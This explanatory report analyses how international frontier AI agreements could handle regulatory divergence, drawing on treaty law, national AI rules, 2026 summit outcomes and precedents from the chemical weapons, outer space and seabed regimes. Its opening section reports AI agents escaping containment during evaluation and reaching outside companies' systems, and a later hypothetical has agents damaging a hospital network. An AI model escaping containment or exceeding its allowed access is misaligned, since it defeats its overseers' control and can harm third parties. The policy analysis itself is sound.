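# Treaty provisions for regulatory divergence in international frontier AI agreements

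## What is regulatory divergence, and where do frontier AI agreements stand?

Regulatory divergence is a growing difference between what two parties' laws, regulators or courts require on a matter that their agreement covers. It affects most long-lived treaties. Parliaments amend statutes, courts issue rulings, and agencies gain or lose staff, so two countries that signed the same text may apply different rules ten years later. Treaty drafters address this with clauses, of varying quality, on consultation, foreign court rulings, acceptance of each other's approvals, dispute settlement, suspension and withdrawal.

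An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, would depend heavily on such clauses because private companies build these models, not the states that would sign the agreement. A frontier developer (a company that trains such models) may have its headquarters in one country, its home state, while it runs data centres in a second and sells access in dozens more, its host states. When the rules of those states diverge, the company has to obey all of them at once.

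### Three sources of divergence

Interpretive divergence occurs when parties keep the agreed text but read it differently. Suppose a treaty requires independent testing before "deployment". One regulator takes deployment to mean release to customers, while another includes any use of the model with access to a live network, even inside the company. The choice determines when the testing duty begins. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic reported that its own models had reached outside systems during tests. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that all of this happened before the systems reached customers. Under the first reading, the testing duty would not yet have applied.

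Diplomats already face this problem. The United States and China agreed on the phrase "strategic stability" at their Beijing summit, but CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* argues that they define it differently.

Divergence can also come from a change in one party's domestic law. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for 18 days because it could not check users' nationality in real time. No treaty prohibited the directive, but if one had promised foreign regulators access to the models for testing, the United States would have immediately been out of compliance, without any change to the treaty's text or interpretation.

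Countries can also diverge in how they enforce the same rule. Two countries may use identical language to require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but one employs inspectors and fines late reports, while the other files them without reading them. This kind of divergence is the hardest to see from abroad because legislatures amend statutes in public, whereas a regulator's leniency leaves little trace. In practice, the three sources of divergence occur together. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared how the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia try to prevent harm from models with serious cyber capabilities, and found differences in scope, legal force and enforcement, according to Biometric Update's summary of his November 2026 paper.

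### What treaty law already provides

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for complying with and interpreting treaties. China acceded to it in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American governments have long treated much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. The three articles most relevant to divergence each relate to one of the sources above.

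Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in force in good faith. A government that writes an agreed testing rule into law but never checks whether developers follow it could therefore be in breach, at least in principle. This would be hard to prove, because the other parties would need information from inside that government's regulator.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its domestic law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. (Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties.) Article 27 determines who is in breach but does not strike down the conflicting law. In 2004, for example, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences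 of 51 Mexican nationals whom the authorities had not properly informed of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed one of the men. The International Court confirmed in 2009 that the United States had remained bound by its international duty throughout. Similarly, if a Californian statute contradicted an AI treaty, the United States would be responsible internationally, but a developer in San Francisco would still have to obey the statute.

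Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter also takes into account later agreements between the parties about what the text means, and later practice that shows such agreement. The ordinary meaning of "deployment" probably favours release to users, but the treaty's purpose, if it is to stop dangerous systems from escaping, favours counting internal use as well. Two interpreters can therefore apply the article in good faith and reach different conclusions, and the article does not provide a judge to choose between them.

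All three rest on the fact that a treaty binds states. This hardly matters for tariffs, because governments set their own. But frontier AI developers normally take their duties from domestic law, so the treaty's effectiveness depends on that law in each country.

### The rules differ already

The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act sorts general-purpose models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals published by the Washington think tank CSIS, developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. At 10^25 operations or more, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the system against intruders. The European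 AI Office can place a smaller model in this upper tier if it judges the model risky enough. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail, including outside evaluation. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The European list of harms goes beyond mass-casualty events to include large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment.

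The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only models above 10^26 operations whose developer took in at least $500 million in the previous year. Illinois added mandatory independent audits in July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the three laws as deliberately coordinated. Their start dates differ, however. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, gives January 2026 for California, January 2027 for New York and 2028 for the Illinois audits. By contrast, a Trump administration order of December 2025 threatens to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflict with national priorities. A discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead turn the state template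 into federal law and override other state rules. None of the bills in Congress had passed when Tam wrote, and federal policy rested mainly on voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord that leading AI companies signed.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that the public cannot use. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Providers are also responsible for the content, which must uphold "core socialist values". The measures do not take compute into account, so they would not cover even a very large model that a Chinese company uses only in-house. More rules may be coming. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should stay under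 human control and called for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

CSIS stresses that nearly everyone on the Western side wants developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. But the rules differ widely in how many models they cover. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above that. The strictest European duties would therefore apply to roughly eighteen models, and the Californian law to three. Reporting deadlines also differ. Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the breach also counts as a reportable incident under state law, the developer has 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours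 in California if someone's life is in imminent danger.

A treaty that adopted only the four common measures would be comparatively easy to sign, at least for Western governments, but it would leave all of these differences for later. CSIS didn't compare any Chinese rules, so its finding of convergence doesn't cover the two countries whose agreement would matter most.

### What governments have agreed

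The United States and China discussed AI for much of 2026 but put little in writing. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, the leaders agreed that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and meet again by November, and that a separate channel would let each side contact the other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

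The two sides did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House announced that they had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account used only "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). More seriously, neither side explained what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

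The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that if AI agents from one country broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government could assure its counterpart that the attack was not deliberate. The mechanism was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), relying on Reuters, reported that the two governments had so far communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

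The November meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding on military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone's choice of target in a border skirmish, while the second might leave that choice to the machine if a person had ordered the operation.

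VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no text that could settle the point. An oral agreement can still bind under general international law, but the Vienna Convention covers written agreements, and there is no wording to interpret under its Article 31. Neither government has published a way to check compliance. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...* adds that they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The understanding concerns armed forces and places no obligations on companies that train models.

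Days before Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) announced the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The signatories agree to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, power and computer networks those supply chains depend on. The declaration deals with access to AI's inputs, and VOA's account of it mentions no limit on what a signatory's own developers may build. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

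China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of them was a G7 or EU member, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The number of signatories has since reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business outlet Klerk.ru. The report also gives 26 November 2026 as a date of entry into force, but does not make clear whether that date applies to the agreement or only to Russia's decree accepting it. WAICO matters because, unlike the summit outcomes, it rests on a founding agreement between states. The tasks these reports describe are cooperative,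 such as sharing technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is also a binding treaty, but GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) predicts that its exemptions for the private sector and for national security will weaken it.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement from September 2026, comes closest of these texts to the subject of frontier development. Alexander Stubb launched it with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN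 member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call's use of "explore" is cautious, and the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no threshold. Hindustan Times (2026) found that the United States, China, Britain and France were all missing from the list at launch. The next opportunities to take the Call further are an informal plenary of the UN General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

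### Who wants a binding agreement

Among governments, the Call's supporters come closest to wanting a treaty, although their text does not use the word. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the basic reason when he said that safeguards have to cross borders because the risks do, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Canada's Mark Carney has called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk".

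In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why a purely national rule might fail. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for an agreement itself. Among lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. If Martin and Kelly are right, one of the standard objections to a treaty, that nobody could check compliance, is much weaker.

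The American government is the clearest opponent. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He fears that rules could destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he believes that whoever wins the AI race wins outright. Bessent argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The government's position is somewhat flexible, though. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying after the summit that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

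China's position is harder to classify. It backs international governance in general terms, hosts WAICO and has invited the United States to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). It did not sign the Call, and nothing it has agreed to in 2026 would require it to restrain its own developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which suggests the talks could become harder if that lead narrowed.

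As of December 2026, no binding agreement limiting frontier AI development was known, so there is no record of how a divergence clause works in one. The evidence has to come from draft texts and from treaties in other fields, where states have argued over such clauses for decades.

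## How does an agreement between states bind a private developer?

A treaty binds only states, so some legal mechanism has to apply its duties to the developer. Negotiators in other fields have used four such mechanisms.

An agreement between states can bind a private developer by four routes. A state can pass a law that turns the treaty's terms into domestic bans, permits and penalties. It can authorise and supervise the company, and answer to other states if it does either carelessly. An international body can sign a contract with the company. The company can also sign a commitment itself, whether or not governments sign too. Negotiators can combine these routes, and deep-sea mining uses the first three. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the precedents that follow.

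| Route | Enforceability | Speed | Risk of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National implementing law | Strong: domestic courts can fine or imprison | Slow to pass and to amend | High: each country drafts and interprets its own version |
| Authorisation and supervision | Depends on the regulator; the state may answer only for its own lack of care | Fairly fast once a licensing agency exists | Medium: shared minimum standards can limit it |
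| Contract with an international body | Good against companies that sign, none against others | Slow to set up, faster afterwards | Low: one text and one counterparty |
| Company's own commitment | Weak | Fast | High: vague terms that each company applies to itself |

### National implementing law

The standard model is Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. Each party must also extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad, set up a national authority as a contact point, and tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, what laws it has passed.

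The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on conduct abroad, in Article VII, applies only to "natural persons" (human beings). If a company makes a banned chemical in a foreign plant, its home state must be able to prosecute any of its own citizens who make the chemical there, but does not have to be able to prosecute the company. This matters little for chemical weapons because nearly every country has joined the convention. But if an AI agreement with a dozen parties copied the wording, it would leave a large gap, because a developer could train a model in a non-party state with locally hired staff and its home state would not have to do anything. The drafters would need to cover companies incorporated in each party, and preferably the foreign subsidiaries they control.

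Implementing legislation also takes time. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for industry in December 1999. Developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time. Other countries were slower, and the OPCW has reported for years that a sizeable minority of its members lack complete legislation.

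Courts can narrow even a complete implementing law. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 act, whose definition closely follows the convention and includes almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court sided with her. Six held that the act did not cover her conduct because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to reach ordinary local crimes, which US states normally prosecute. The other three thought that the act plainly covered her conduct but exceeded Congress's power.

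*Bond* made the American ban narrower than its wording suggests, although the convention's text did not change and no other party had a vote in the case. For frontier AI, the risk of a similar narrowing is limited. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a model for customers worldwide would be hard to treat as a local crime, and Congress can regulate it as interstate commerce without relying on the treaty. *Bond* would matter more in marginal cases, for example if prosecutors charged a student who had removed the safeguards from a freely available model. An implementing law could reduce the risk by listing the activities and people it covers.

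### A draft agreement for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies this route to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under their draft, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations and not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the state must report it to a central technical body before it starts, even if a company is doing the training. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing.

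The company never becomes a party to the agreement, although foreign inspectors would be in its building. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the American chemical weapons act and the Clean Air Act amendments that carried out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer.

The draft's list of definitions omits "jurisdiction", a term that matters when a project crosses borders. Suppose a British company's employee in Canada starts a training run on chips in the United Arab Emirates. Britain has jurisdiction over the employer, Canada over the employee, and the Emirates over the chips. If all three states had joined the agreement, each would apparently have to stop the run if it were prohibited and report it if it were permitted.

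This overlap is useful for prohibitions, because a prohibited run would go ahead only if all three governments failed to stop it. It is less useful for permits, because the three regulators might disagree about whether further training of an old model counts as a new run, and the company would need an answer that satisfied all of them. The draft reduces this problem by having the technical body set the thresholds and by tying approval to the facility. It also requires each state to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The location of the chips would therefore matter most. The arrangement would be clearer if a clause named the state where the chips are located as the lead regulator, while the other two kept their duty to stop prohibited runs.

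The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. But a national statute with a fixed number would still contain the old threshold. The United States could not easily avoid this by automatically accepting the international body's decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members had made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. It saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make binding domestic rules. Congress could instead order an American agency to adopt each new threshold by emergency rule, although companies could still challenge the rule in court.

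### Letting each party choose

The Council of Europe's convention on AI gives governments far more freedom in how they treat private developers. Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare how it will meet this duty, and can amend its declaration at any time.

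The argument for this option is that it allowed more states to sign. GPPi reports that American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only public uses of AI, partly because they did not want to get ahead of Congress, which had not settled on a domestic approach. Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility on private companies. Many EU governments accepted a looser text because they valued wide membership and the AI Act would bind companies in their own market anyway. A government can still join if it cannot predict what its legislature will pass, and countries with different legal systems may achieve similar results by different means.

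Civil society groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a declaration of principles. A more specific objection is that the option builds divergence into the agreement. One party could pass a binding statute for developers while another relied on voluntary guidelines, and both might comply. If the first later switched to guidelines, it would only have to amend its declaration. The other parties would struggle to identify a breach to take to consultation or to the convention's dispute procedure.

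This objection is especially strong for frontier AI because private companies do most of the work, so the optional part of the convention would cover most of the important activity. Article 3 also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. Other governments can at least learn what to expect from the declarations. A frontier agreement could keep some of the flexibility by specifying the required result, such as independent testing before any internal use, and letting each party choose the legal instrument. It could also require parties to give notice before amending their declarations.

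The EU, Britain, the United States and seven other states signed the convention when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members (LexBlog, 2024). When its status was last confirmed, in late 2025, Canada and Japan had also signed, but it did not yet have the ratifications it needed. Each state must report on its measures within two years of becoming bound by the convention, and these reports would give the first real evidence of how far the declarations differ.

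### Authorisation and supervision

International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs, for private actors who work under its instructions, direction or control, and for private conduct that it adopts as its own. OpenAI's actions are therefore not acts of the United States merely because the company is American. Treaties can add to this rule.

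Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continuously supervise them. The wording was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well.

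The treaty does not define "national activities" or explain which state is the "appropriate" one when several are involved, and supervision can fail even when the appropriate state is obvious. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it doubted that others could track them. The commission later obtained a $900,000 settlement, so the United States could punish its company for a launch abroad, but only after the satellites were in orbit. A home state would face the same difficulty if its developer had already trained and released a model overseas.

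The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea takes a milder approach to mining the seabed beyond national waters. A company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a state party to the convention. Nauru, a Pacific island state with roughly ten thousand people, wanted to sponsor a company called Nauru Ocean Resources but feared that an accident could cost the country more than it could pay. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states are responsible for.

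In its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the chamber described the sponsor's main duty as due diligence. The state must use adequate means and its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules, but it does not guarantee that the company will. It needs laws and regulations, as well as officials to enforce them, and must keep these measures under review. A contract with the company is not enough. The standard of diligence is higher for more dangerous activities and can change as scientific knowledge improves. Sponsors also have some direct duties, such as taking a precautionary approach and making sure that the company assesses environmental effects.

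Under the seabed rules, a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If it adopted reasonably appropriate laws and enforcement measures, it does not pay for harm that its contractor caused by breaking the rules. Suppose an AI treaty used the same rule, and a home state licensed a developer, inspected it and ordered it to fix a weak containment system. If the developer secretly ignored the order and its AI agents damaged a hospital network abroad, the home state would probably owe nothing. The hospital would have to sue the developer, which might not have enough money. The chamber recognised this gap in the seabed rules and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover it.

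Due diligence suits a fast-moving technology because the expected level of care can rise without a treaty amendment. It also allows divergence, since two governments can both be diligent while running different licensing systems. The chamber limited this divergence by holding that national rules may not be less strict than the Authority's, and that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same basic duties. It warned that companies might otherwise set up in "sponsoring States of convenience" with weak rules. An AI agreement would need a similar minimum standard, as well as staff and money for countries that host large data centres but have small regulators.

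### A contract with an international body

The seabed system relies on sponsors but also binds the company directly. In its contract with the Authority, the company accepts the Authority's rules and decisions as enforceable against it. The Authority can impose fines and, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or end the company's rights. Disputes under the contract have their own procedure, which is one of the developer's remedies.

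This is the most attractive of the four routes for dealing with regulatory divergence. Every contractor signs largely the same standard terms and deals with the same organisation, so a difference between Nauruan and German law does not change what the contract requires. The contractor also owes its duties directly to an institution that can act on a breach without waiting for the contractor's home state.

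Companies accept these terms because the Authority can give them an internationally recognised right to the minerals. An AI body would have no comparable right to offer, because developers can train models without one. Governments would have to create an incentive, for example by agreeing that large data centres on their territory may rent computing power only to developers that have a contract with the body. That restriction would require national laws, so the contracts could not replace them. The system could also take years to set up. States adopted the law of the sea convention in 1982, it entered into force in 1994, and the Authority signed its first exploration contracts in 2001.

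### A developer that changes its supervising state

Both supervision and contracts become weaker if the company can find a more accommodating government. The seabed rules cover changes of sponsor within the system. When a state gives notice that it will stop sponsoring a company, the sponsorship ends within six months, or on a later date if the state chooses one. The company loses its contract unless it finds another sponsor by then. The old sponsor remains responsible for obligations that arose during its sponsorship.

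In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek American permission to mine instead of the Authority's, because the Authority had spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. The Canadian company owns Nauru Ocean Resources, the firm behind Nauru's question to the chamber, and a second contractor that Tonga sponsors. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention, and a 1980 statute lets its ocean agency, NOAA, license American companies to mine the international seabed. President Trump ordered faster permits on 24 April, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied for two exploration licences and a permit for commercial mining.

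Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, objected that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. But Nauru continued to sponsor its contractor and signed an updated agreement with it, so the parent company could keep its position in the international system while its American subsidiary applied to mine outside it. In January 2026 NOAA merged its licence and permit procedures, and the company submitted a new combined application. The agency had not yet decided on it.

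The episode is a warning for AI because the company needed only a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, and did not have to move its ships or most of its staff. The law of the sea convention requires a second sponsor when another state or its nationals effectively control the contractor, but the Authority accepted Nauru alone as the sponsor of a company with a foreign parent. An AI agreement should therefore take account of who controls the whole corporate group, and apply its duties to the parent as well as to the licensed subsidiary.

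States can also attach duties to things that are harder to move than a registered office. The Metals Company's offshore partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and a smelter in Japan has processed its nodules. Both countries belong to the convention and could put pressure on those businesses. Frontier developers similarly depend on chips, electricity and customers. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and central approval before anyone transferred AI chips, even within one country. The EU's AI Act covers developers that sell models in the European market, wherever they have their headquarters. A developer could still relocate, but it would have to give up computing power or revenue to escape these controls.

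If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, as it has with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, American developers might not need to relocate to have a home state outside it. Host states would then have to rely on their own control over data centres and markets, or on promises from the companies.

### Commitments that companies sign

Such promises are already the main form of frontier AI commitment, since governments can announce them without legislation. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. The companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the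 monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe one testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could carry out the same promise in six ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies added at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also aim to meet by 31 January.

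The companies made these promises to the White House, and day to day the reports go to their own boards. A foreign government has no claim if a company misses a deadline. American law may provide some indirect enforcement because it prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission has used that prohibition against companies that falsely claimed to follow the EU–US Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting personal data. It could perhaps do the same with a developer that falsely claimed to have an external auditor. Baker Botts reports that the commission is already investigating AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, though the firm does not connect the investigation to breaches of the accord.

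The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 is unusual because governments and companies signed the same text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This last commitment avoids one of the likely disputes over "deployment" because it applies before a model reaches customers.

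Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from open models. The signatories promise strict compliance with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so Mistral and OpenAI could make the same promise but have to meet different standards in France and the United States. According to Libnanews (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Libnanews also found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

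It is unclear to whom the companies owe these duties. The declaration creates no body that can receive a complaint, and even the published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch government's list. The French group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power. The declaration does reach three major American developers, even though the US government took part in the talks but did not sign. A treaty could not have reached them without US consent. Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody could compel them to.

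Testing agreements between a company and a government institute make it clearer to whom the company has made its promise. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Each promise is to one institute in one country, and other governments receive results only if the institute or the company shares them. Britain's early experience suggests that a general pledge of access is less reliable. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, leading developers agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had not given the British institute access to their latest models before release.

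The United States expanded voluntary testing in 2026. A presidential order in June called for a framework for government review of frontier models before release, and officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The administration planned to brief selected companies privately. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies without a briefing could find it difficult to decide whether to take part. A coalition argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed full access to the framework while it worked on legislation. Foreign regulators would also need access if their governments wanted to rely on American reviews or compare them with their own.

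## How can courts and regulators in different countries be kept to one reading of the rules?

Even if foreign regulators could see the American review framework, they would still be free to interpret it differently from American regulators. Treaty drafters try to prevent this with case-law reference clauses, which require one party's courts or authorities to follow, or take account of, the other's rulings. Most of the tested examples are European, because several of the EU's neighbours share many of its rules but not its courts.

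### From no effect to a binding answer

The weakest version gives foreign rulings no effect. The EU and Britain chose it for their post-Brexit trade deal, the *Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (Council of the European Union, 2021). Under Article 4, an interpretation by one side's courts does not bind the other side's courts, and neither side has to read the agreement in line with the other's domestic law. If an AI agreement copied this article, an English court could decide that "deployment" excludes a company's internal use of a model, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide the opposite. Neither court would breach the agreement by ignoring the other. Either side could raise the difference in the Partnership Council, a joint committee led by a British minister and a European commissioner, but the council could recommend a common reading only if both sides agreed to it.

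The 2007 Lugano Convention goes a step further by requiring courts to consider each other's decisions. It determines which country's courts hear cross-border civil cases involving the EU, Denmark, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, and when the others must enforce the judgment. Under Article 1 of its Protocol 2, a court must "pay due account to the principles laid down by" relevant decisions of the other parties' courts and of the EU's Court of Justice, but can depart from them for a good reason. Ireland's implementing law repeats the duty almost word for word in section 20C (Irish Statute Book, *Jurisdiction of Courts and Enforcement of Judgments (Amendment) Act 2012*, 2012), so Irish judges have this duty under a statute as well as under the treaty.

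The duty to pay due account is formally mutual, since a German court must also consider Norwegian rulings. But the EU's Court of Justice has far more influence than any other court, because its rulings bind German courts, though not Norwegian ones.

In the European Economic Area (EEA), the duty to follow the EU court is stricter for older rulings than for newer ones. The EEA extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have their own court, the EFTA Court, and their own regulator, the EFTA Surveillance Authority. Where EEA rules are identical in substance to EU rules, Article 6 of the EEA Agreement requires the parties to interpret them in conformity with the EU court's rulings from before the agreement was signed on 2 May 1992. For later rulings, Article 3 of a separate agreement among the EFTA states requires the EFTA Court and the Surveillance Authority only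 to pay due account to the principles in those rulings.

The cut-off date is sensible because national parliaments could read the old rulings before they ratified the agreement, but nobody could know what the EU court would decide later. An AI treaty could not use a date in quite this way, because almost no rulings would exist when it was signed. The parties could instead agree on an annex of worked examples that courts must follow. One example could settle whether a model with access to a company's own live network counts as deployed.

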